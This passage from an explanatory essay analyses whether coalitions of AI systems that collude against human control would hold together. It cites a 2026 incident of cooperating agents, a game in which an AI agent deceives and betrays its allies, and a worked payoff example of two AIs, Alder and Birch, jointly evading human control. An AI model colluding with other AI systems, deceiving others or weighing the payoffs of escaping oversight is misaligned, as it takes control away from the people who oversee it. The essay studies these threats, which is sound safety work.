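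Copies of an AI system can have different tasks, memories and instructions. One participant in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* asks what would happen if billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann decided they should be in charge. Another replies that cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself isn't trivial.

The July 2026 incident is mixed evidence on whether coalitions of AI systems would hold together. According to Redwood Research, whose staff took part in the investigation, a second OpenAI model accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so most of the agents that cooperated were probably copies of one model. Many of them helped the group at the expense of their own task. But METR also found conflicts between agents and cases in which some pressured others to make sacrifices. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an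 online post about the same investigation, one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

Counting the parties in a coalition by their goals therefore makes more sense than counting the agents running. If 1,000 agents run on two models with different goals, and each model's copies agree with each other, the coalition may have only two members. It would then be more vulnerable to a dispute between the two models than to a defection by any single agent.

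### When one member absorbs the rest

A coalition could also end because its strongest member takes over the others. States have done this, as when Germany annexed Austria in 1938, but conquering and governing a country takes a lot of resources. A powerful AI system might be able to modify a weaker one, or cut off its computing power and replace it with more copies of itself.

O'Neill and colleagues describe a game in which an AI agent, playing Yellow, used its allies and then discarded them. Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, formed alliances with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it and renewed the alliance to get Blue's support. Yellow then betrayed Blue and won. The game allows only one winner, so it encourages discarding allies more than a situation in which several members could succeed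 together.

If weaker members expect to be absorbed, they have a reason to leave as soon as one system starts to pull ahead, which strengthens the case for the power predictor. If they don't expect it, the coalition ends without making people any safer, because people then face one system with all the coalition's resources. In the research on states, an alliance that ends in absorption counts as a violation, just like one whose members separate, but the difference would be crucial for AI systems.

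### A worked example with two predictors

Suppose two AI systems, Alder and Birch, belong to different developers and help each other evade human control. Birch then faces a shift in relative capability and an outside offer. The numbers are invented, and the example makes these assumptions:

1. Alder and Birch have different goals, and each chooses whatever gives it the highest expected value.
2. If both continue, they have a 30% chance of success. If either leaves, the attempt fails.
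3. Success is worth 100 in total, which they divide in proportion to their capability. Failure is worth nothing.
4. People offer Birch a payment worth 20 if it reveals the plan, and Birch sees a 50% chance that they will pay.
5. Alder cannot punish Birch for leaving.

At first the two are equally capable, so Birch expects 0.30 × 50 = 15 from continuing. The human offer is worth 0.50 × 20 = 10, so Birch stays.

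A few months later, Alder's developer releases a version that is three times as capable as Birch. The chance of success rises to 36%, but Birch's share falls to 25, so continuing is now worth only 0.36 × 25 = 9 for Birch. The table shows Birch's choice with and without each change.

| | No human offer | Human offer worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capability | Stays (15 against 0) | Stays (15 against 10) |
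| Alder three times as capable | Stays (9 against 0) | Leaves (9 against 10) |

It takes both changes to make Birch leave. A model that multiplies separate hazard ratios, as Leeds and Savun's does, would miss this pattern. The upgrade also makes it easier for people to win Birch over. Before it, Birch would have accepted the offer only if it saw more than a 75% chance of payment, and afterwards 45% is enough.

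Alder could try to keep Birch by promising it a share of 30 instead of 25. If Birch fully trusted the promise, continuing would be worth 10.8 to it. But once they had succeeded, Alder could go back to the division its strength allows. Birch would stay only if it thought Alder was at least 56% likely to keep its word.

The result also depends on the other assumptions. If Alder could retaliate and reduce Birch's payoff by 2, the human offer would be worth only 8 and Birch would stay. If Birch behaved like most agents in Cahyono's experiment, which kept colluding after learning that the reward had stopped, it might not reconsider the arrangement.
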